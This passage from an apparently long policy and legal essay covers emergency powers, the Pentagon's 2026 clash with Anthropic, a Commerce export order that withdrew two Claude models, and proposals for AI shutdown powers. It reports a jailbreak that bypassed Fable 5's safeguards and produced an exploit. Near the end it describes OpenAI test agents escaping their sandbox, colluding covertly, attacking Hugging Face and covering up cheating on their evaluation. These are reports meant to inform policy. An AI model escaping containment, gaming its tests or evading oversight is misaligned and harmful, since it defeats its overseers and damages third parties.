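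Many of the powers also ended, and stay-at-home orders in most democracies lasted weeks or months. Governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule, according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*. A study of states that formally suspended treaty rights, *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that most did not use the suspension to commit more rights abuses. Democracy gave less protection against such abuses where it was already in decline. Judicial resistance also hindered efforts against the virus in some countries, where courts forced governments to withdraw useful quarantine and testing rules, according to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*.

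Surveillance is harder to assess. Nona Mamulashvili, a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, claims that temporary data powers almost never disappear, but she gives only examples, without a count. Britain and Germany both retired their contact-tracing apps in 2023. But Singapore's government admitted in 2021 that the police could use its tracing data in criminal investigations, after ministers had said the data would be used only to trace infections.

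France is the clearest example of emergency powers becoming permanent, but those powers came from its earlier emergency over terrorism. Parliament extended that emergency six times, and police carried out more than 4,000 searches without a judge's warrant. The measures fell disproportionately on Muslims, as Johnson notes, and the country's highest administrative court often applied a weaker standard than the strictest scrutiny it had promised. A law passed in October 2017 kept the powers to restrict suspects' movements, set up security perimeters and close places of worship, but it was milder than the emergency regime because searches now needed a judge's approval. Parliament set these powers to expire at the end of 2020, then extended them, and made them permanent in July 2021.

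The same parliament treated its pandemic powers differently. It created a special health emergency in March 2020, extended it several times, and let it lapse in the summer of 2022. The virus had become less dangerous by then, while the threat of terrorism remained, which explains part of the difference. But lockdowns had also confined nearly every voter in France, whereas few voters expected the police to restrict their movements as terrorism suspects. As Waldron's argument about whose liberty is lost would suggest, legislators had much more reason to end restrictions on everyone than restrictions on terrorism suspects.

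## The Pentagon's demand on Anthropic, 2026

In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the AI company Anthropic supply the military on his terms. He wanted to remove limits that Anthropic had set on the use of its models, whereas the pandemic orders, and the export order that withdrew two AI models in June, restricted what people and businesses could do. Hegseth did not carry out the threat. He instead declared Anthropic a risk to national security, and two federal courts later ruled in opposite directions on his use of two similar laws.

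### The ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main product and a general-purpose model, since 2024. The terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon saw no security risk in these terms at the time, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

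That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two above. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring officials to put "any lawful use" terms in all the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, kept exchanging draft contract language by email.

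Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

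At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began ending their use of Claude.

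The formal papers, dated 3 March, reached Anthropic the next day. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

### The two sides' reasons

Hegseth argued that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations, which belong to an elected commander-in-chief. According to the radio station WFMD, his spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits would have barely restricted the military. But officials could still reasonably object to a contract that let a supplier decide what counts as surveillance or autonomy.

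Michael gave a more practical reason. He said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December meeting that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to depend on such a call in the middle of an operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an earlier operation, though Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

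Michael went further in a November interview on the business channel CNBC. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan account of the interview, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management. This is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that Anthropic had offered to drop every restriction except the two limits.

Amodei defended keeping those two limits partly on grounds of reliability, writing to Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law was not enough. For example, a model might use purchased location records to follow millions of people, where an analyst could follow only a few. Amodei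 repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's argument is a good reason for the military to buy its AI elsewhere, but a much weaker reason to force a company to sell or to punish it for refusing. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thinks that neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic should set the rules for military AI, and that the dispute arose because Congress had not set them.

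### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the act in September 1950, modelling it on the war powers laws of 1941 and 1942. According to Neenan and Nicastro (2023), in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, a report for Congress, it originally had seven titles, including powers to requisition property, fix wages and prices, and settle some labour disputes. Congress let four titles lapse in 1953, the requisition power among them. Three remain:

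- Title I lets the president put the government's orders ahead of other customers' orders, make companies accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities.
- Title III offers money: loans, loan guarantees, advance purchases and equipment for private factories. Trump used it on 22 October 2026 to expand oil production and refining, as Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) summarises.
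- Title VII contains definitions, a power to gather information, and a procedure for voluntary agreements among companies. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* describes its use in 2026 to bring arms makers together over munitions shortages.

All of this depends on how the Defense Production Act defines "national defense". The definition covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, aid to foreign militaries, emergency preparedness, the protection of critical infrastructure, and directly related activities. Congress has widened it over the years, and the president can use Title I without declaring an emergency. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention. That complaint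 applies less to the Pentagon's demand on Anthropic, because the act was meant for supplying the armed forces.

Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that President Biden's reporting order for AI developers relied on Title VII of the act. Hegseth, however, was probably threatening to use Title I. Biden's order, since rescinded, made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act does not cover AI at all, but it did not establish that a president may dictate how a company sells its models.

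The act has a sunset clause, though not a very effective one. Congress had renewed it 53 times by 2023. When it lapsed in October 1990, Congress waited until August 1991 to renew it, retroactively to the day it expired. When Hegseth made his threat, the act ran through September 2026. Trump's oil order came three weeks after the threat, so the administration at least regarded the act as still in force. Regular expiry gives Congress a chance to narrow the law, but after more than fifty renewals, Congress is unlikely to let it lapse because of one dispute.

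### Three possible orders

Hegseth did not spell out what he would order Anthropic to do. The legal answer depends on this, and three different orders were possible.

The mildest option would have required Anthropic to serve the military first. If the company were short of computing capacity, the army's work would run before that of a hospital chain. The department uses this power routinely, including for software, and Rozenshtein considers its legality well established. Under Jackson's categories, the president's authority to give such an order would be at its strongest, because Congress had plainly authorised it. But priority would not have helped Hegseth, since Anthropic was not making the military wait.

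The second order would have required Anthropic to supply Claude as it was, but without the contractual limits. Its legality depends on whether that is the same product on different terms or a new product. The government would say that the model itself doesn't change. Lin's findings support this, because the limits on military use were purely contractual and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Title I also lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them.

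If the company is right, the government needs a broad reading of the act. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have read it to mean that the government can make a company accept contracts for things it does not ordinarily supply. James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, prefers a narrow reading. He argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to give the president so much power. The Commerce Department's regulations partly support his view. They normally let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, but the department can direct otherwise.

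Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favours the government in this second case, and that seems right. If an aluminium company in 1951 had refused to let its metal go into bombs, few judges would have taken its side. Anthropic's position is somewhat better because it also claimed that its product was unfit for the intended use, which an aluminium maker could not have said. The government's case is harder to make because presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have had little occasion to define it. Rozenshtein adds that the major questions doctrine, over which the majority in the tariff case split, would count against a novel use.

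The third order would have required Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer resisted certain tasks, which looks much more like demanding a new product. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that nobody can update a Claude model like ordinary software, and that the company must train a new one to replace it. The government could point to the act's definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology item. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give it. The FBI relied on a much older law that only fills gaps in court procedure, so the Pentagon would have started from a stronger position.

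Forced retraining also raises a free-speech objection. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people express views they reject, and Anthropic could argue that it expresses its values when it decides what a model should refuse to do. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that companies express themselves through some of the algorithms that select and arrange content, but several justices questioned how widely this applies. If Mark and Scher are right that the First Amendment probably does not cover model weights, an order to change them may not compel speech. An order that made engineers write new principles and examples for training would be easier to challenge.

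The government could reply that no one would mistake a military system's output for Anthropic's opinion. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), holding that the government could require law schools to admit military recruiters because a school does not endorse recruiters by hosting them. But redesigning a model demands far more of its makers than hosting a recruiter demands of a law school. Anthropic's objection would probably succeed against an order to instil particular attitudes in Claude, and perhaps fail against an order to stop Claude from refusing a defined set of lawful tasks.

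Michael's memorandum justifying the designation warned that Anthropic might hide biases or backdoors in its models. If the department really feared this, it also had a strong practical reason not to force the same company's engineers to build it a new model.

Hegseth did not need to win any of these arguments for the threat to be useful. Defying a valid order under the act is a crime, so Anthropic would probably have had to comply under protest and ask a court for emergency relief. Baker observes that officials can get a result from potential authority alone, without invoking the law. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. If a company gives in to a threat, a judge has nothing to review, and legislators won't hear of it unless someone complains.

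### Exclusion under two procurement laws

An order under the Defense Production Act would have forced Anthropic to sell to the military, while the supply-chain designation barred it from doing so. A company that is forced to sell still gets paid but loses control over how the customer uses its product, whereas an excluded company keeps that control but loses the business.

Lin and Rozenshtein both find it hard to see how the same technology could be too essential to do without and too dangerous to use. The government could partly answer that when an essential supplier might refuse to perform, the military can reduce the risk by either binding the supplier or replacing it. This would explain why Hegseth presented the two threats as alternatives, but not why contractors had to give up all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

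Hegseth relied on two statutes. The older one, section 3252 of Title 10, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about foreign attacks through imported technology. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Before excluding a company, the Secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and notify Congress. This amounts to a small proportionality test. The administrative record did not mention any less intrusive measure the department had considered, although ending the contract was an obvious one.

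The newer statute, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and it covers those who may "otherwise manipulate" a product as well as saboteurs. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), which is sympathetic to the Pentagon, explains that this wording let the department argue that Anthropic's openly stated restrictions were themselves the risk, because commanders could not be certain that Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it.

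Neither law creates a general blacklist. Lin found that section 3252 does not let the Secretary bar a company from doing business with other agencies or make contractors stop unrelated dealings with it. Anthropic told the court that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm. The courts limited the damage, and in November the company sold shares to the public at a valuation that CNBC put at almost $2 trillion. A smaller supplier might not have survived long enough to benefit from a ruling.

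### The two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March over the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders, and Lin suspended them with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Challenges to a section 4713 designation go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic brought a second case there. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported that three judges refused to suspend that designation on 8 April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's supply of AI during the war with Iran.

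Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had violated due process by giving it no hearing beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet the definition in section 3252. Hegseth's entire justification was Michael's four-page memorandum, dated three days after the social media posts. Its main charge was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But Anthropic showed that it can't change a model, shut it down or see the military's queries after delivery, and the government eventually dropped the claim.

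The government's remaining argument was about trust. The memorandum said the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated this as direct evidence that officials were punishing speech. The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused its terms silently. Lin answered that the department had accepted tighter terms for two years without complaint, and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

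On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national security tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant, because the newer law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They rejected the retaliation claim, holding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, did not think Congress had meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

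The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, and the two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, but their views of the motive are harder to reconcile. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit, since he tied the designation to the contract terms before Amodei's public refusal. The language of the posts supports Lin. So does the breadth of the ban, since an official who only doubted that a product would work had no need to forbid every defence contractor to deal with its maker.

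The D.C. Circuit's reasoning is weaker on procedure. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the majority, via Anthropic's petition, as holding that the lack of a prior hearing was harmless because a hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. By that reasoning, officials who have already made up their minds owe a company the least procedure. A hearing might also have exposed the mistake about remote access in March, before the department had built its case on it.

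The two rulings together leave the Pentagon free to remove Claude from its systems and to bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. They don't ban it from the rest of the government. Lin's judgment also covers final orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, but it doesn't require the Pentagon to buy anything from the company.

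Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). This is a serious worry, since most software comes with terms of use and many products refuse some instructions. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

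Congress may settle the matter for other companies first. *Dispatch from Anthropic v Department of War summary judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of Lin's July hearing, mentions a defence bill that would stop the department from designating an American company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

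## The export order that withdrew two AI models, June 2026

Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's designation in court when a second department acted against it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the company in a private letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls 18 days later. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

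### The voluntary review of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Its opening section says the administration refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The same agencies were to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and to design a voluntary framework for developers.

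A participating developer gives the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before releasing it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary in form but backed by significant new machinery.

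The order also states that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute applauded this, as Brown reports in *Do You Trust the Government to Control AI?*. But he warned that the order had no clear criteria for which models it covered and gave officials a say in choosing the trusted partners. He said this could let an administration use the order against companies it was in conflict with. The agencies had until 1 August to set their threshold, so there may have been no agreed test to apply to Fable on 12 June.

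### From launch to recall and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that might help a cyberattacker. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

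Within three days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reported a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. Reddie (2026) says in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the warning reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a person close to Anthropic said that officials asked in their first call for Fable to be taken down within 90 minutes but gave no details, and that the company never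 refused to fix anything.

Anthropic received the letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, at 5:21 p.m. The restrictions applied "until further notice". Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter, says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. A wilful violation of the export statute can bring up to 20 years in prison, which helps to explain why Anthropic shut the models down the same night.

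Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day.

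Lutnick's final letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, records what Anthropic agreed to do. It would look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The company's own account, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), lists four commitments:

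- Government evaluators get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic notifies officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It works with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

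Anthropic says some of this continued earlier cooperation. But the commitments outlast the order, and a company that has just lost its best products for more than two weeks is in a weak position to refuse them.

### How serious was the flaw?

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability, a detail missing from Anthropic's first statement. Anthropic then tested other models, including some much weaker than Fable, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration.

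Officials described a far worse problem. Sacks spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon", and Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities. By 24 June the government had still not publicly explained its concern, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

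Anthropic had a stake in the results of its own tests, but the way the dispute ended fits its account somewhat better. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests, and the department let Fable return. Officials who believed that the public could use Mythos's full abilities would probably have wanted more than a fix for one technique.

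The jailbreak does not explain the whole order either. It concerned Fable's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. A jailbreak is also as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials were also worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos. That worry would explain why the order covered Mythos and why it was an export order, but the report relies on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

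### Licences by letter

The legal basis for the order is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The bureau usually does this through published rules, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter saying that a certain kind of transaction now requires a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation.

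The bureau fairly often uses such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

That included people in the United States, because of a rule on "deemed exports". If an American company shows controlled source code to a French engineer in California on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to France. The rule exists because the engineer could take what she has learned home with her. It does not apply to citizens or lawful permanent residents.

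Lutnick's letter applied the same idea to the use of a model. Suppose a bank in New York has built Fable into software used by 500 employees, one of whom is a French analyst on a visa. Anthropic receives the bank's requests but does not know who typed them. To be sure it doesn't serve the analyst without a licence, it must cut off the whole bank. Anthropic had the same problem with hundreds of millions of users. The letter also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company might have needed some of them to fix the flaw.

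Lawyers doubt that using a model counts as an export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and the bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users see its answers but not its weights or source code.

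The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can send a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation, which Anthropic has complained about. But people can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the deemed-export rule still exempts finished programs. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build cyberweapons. That might justify banning those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were unreliable, which was the point in dispute.

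Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain". The doubts seem stronger, because the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if the law already covered it. If using a model is an export, the president's power is at its greatest under Justice Jackson's categories, because Congress has authorised controls on exports, but if it is not, no statute authorised the letter.

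### What a court could review

Nobody had declared an emergency. The 2018 Act gives the department a standing power with no expiry date, but Lutnick used it the way officials use emergency powers. The history of the export rules shows how standing and emergency powers can merge. After an earlier export law lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the rules in force for 17 years under a declared emergency, until Congress made the authority permanent.

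Lutnick cited a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Congress required officials to identify such technologies through a process that includes public comment. Anthropic could have argued that no such process had covered a three-day-old model, and the government might have replied that a 2018 consultation had covered AI in general. Lutnick also cited a regulation on exports for use by military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but his letter did not say what that use would be.

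Getting a judge to review any of this is difficult. The Act exempts the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people usually challenge federal agencies. A company can appeal within the department. It can also argue in court that the decision is unconstitutional or that officials plainly exceeded the statute, but judges rarely accept the second argument.

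Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, challenged the order in court before Anthropic did. It had built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. It sued in Washington on 23 June, claiming among other things that the order exceeded the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company called the harm "existential" because competitors would gain a lasting advantage. A week after the suit, the department withdrew the order, which left little for a judge to suspend. A short order does less harm to those it affects, but it can also end before any court rules on it.

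### Export licences and free speech

American courts have considered before whether export licences can restrict speech. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon. When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it, officials told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him, two to one. It held that source code written for other programmers to read is expression, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for appeals and allowed no review in court. By then the controls on encryption had moved to the Commerce Department's export regulations, which Lutnick used in 2026.

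*Bernstein* is a weak precedent, however. The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, and the government relaxed its rules before any challenge reached the Supreme Court. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. But it said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in controlling it. A year later, a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function.

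These cases help Anthropic less than they seem to, because Bernstein wanted to publish something for people to read, whereas Anthropic keeps Fable's weights secret. Mark and Scher also compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the *Bernstein* ruling did not cover. A researcher who posted weights online with a paper about them would be closer to Bernstein's position, but would still have to persuade a court that the weights themselves communicate anything.

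The argument from outputs is better. Mark and Scher think that text a person produces with a language model is probably that person's speech, even if the model distorts what the person meant. They also stress listeners' rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, although the foreign authors had no rights at stake. A lawyer who used Fable to draft a brief could make both arguments.

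The government would answer that it restricted a tool because of its use in cyberattacks, not because of the ideas people expressed with it, and that Anthropic's other models remained available. A court that accepted this would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a restriction to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The June order might well fail even that test, because it stopped lawyers from drafting and scientists from writing with the two models to prevent a few kinds of cybersecurity request. A better filter could block those requests, and eventually did.

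Mark and Scher classify a licence requirement for releasing a model as an administrative prior restraint, which needs procedural safeguards to be lawful. Lutnick's letter set no criteria for a model to meet and put the burden of applying on Anthropic. If Fable's answers count as protected speech, a judge would object to the letter on most of the same grounds as the *Bernstein* court did to the encryption rules. The judge might still hesitate, as the one in the *Progressive* case did, to risk a catastrophe to correct a temporary wrong.

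### Speed, secrecy and the choice of customers

The administration acted within three days of a launch to hundreds of millions of people. Writing a public rule would have taken months, and publishing the details of an unrepaired jailbreak would have told attackers how to use it. Anthropic argued that controlling Fable achieved little because other models could already do what the jailbroken Fable did. Hoefer replies that nobody can take back a dangerous ability once it has spread, and that a government that waits for proof that the ability is new may act too late. He thinks critics dismiss this point too easily. The order was also brief, and Lutnick relaxed it in stages as the talks progressed.

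Speed is the most convincing part of this defence. Secrecy can justify keeping the jailbreak from the public, but not from the company that had to repair it, and Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence on the first day. The order ended quickly as much by luck as by design, since the letter had no end date and nobody outside the department had to approve keeping it in force. Under Ackerman's scheme, the executive would have needed a vote within two weeks at most.

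Because the government published no reasons, it was hard to tell whether the order was a security measure or a punishment. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, and the government reportedly had no plans to control comparable models. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. None of this proves that Commerce acted out of hostility, and officials could say that they singled out Anthropic because only it had failed to cooperate. Even a short explanation would have let outsiders judge. The order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models.

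R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter amounted to the preclearance regime that the 2 June order had disclaimed. This is legally overstated, because the order says only that it does not itself authorise licensing, and Commerce relied on a different statute. But the criticism is fair in practice, because a developer that had read the order would have thought it could release a model without permission. Three days after releasing a model, Anthropic learned that it did need permission.

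The partial reopening on 26 June raised a further objection. Lutnick's letter allowed the organisations listed in an annex, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. A listed company could resume work while an unlisted competitor waited, and the department had published no standard for getting onto the list.

In late June the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of partners approved by the government. The request was not legally binding, but OpenAI complied. A competitor's best models were under an export order at the time, so OpenAI had reason to wonder what would happen if it refused. The company said that it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", according to Gold in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the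 idea of the government picking the customers".

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic accepted the power in principle, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the letter, Dario Amodei had proposed such a power, based on third-party assessments and with protection against political favouritism.

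## Proposals to let governments shut down AI models

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own, could mount cyberattacks. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face in an attack that ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

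METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the agents had begun cooperating covertly before the attack (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

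Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* accepts that the agents violated instructions and covered up cheating, but sees little evidence that they acted of their own volition. Whether they did matters less to a regulator than it might seem, because somebody has to stop software that is breaking into other companies either way.

*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that President Trump has hinted that the means to shut down AI models already exist, saying that we "always have something to stop them". But no federal law requires such means, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington non-profit, told Computer Weekly that no law guarantees that the makers of the most powerful models can shut one down when it escapes human control. This gap is the best argument for legislation, and it supports two separate measures,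 a duty on companies to build an off switch and a power for officials to use it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

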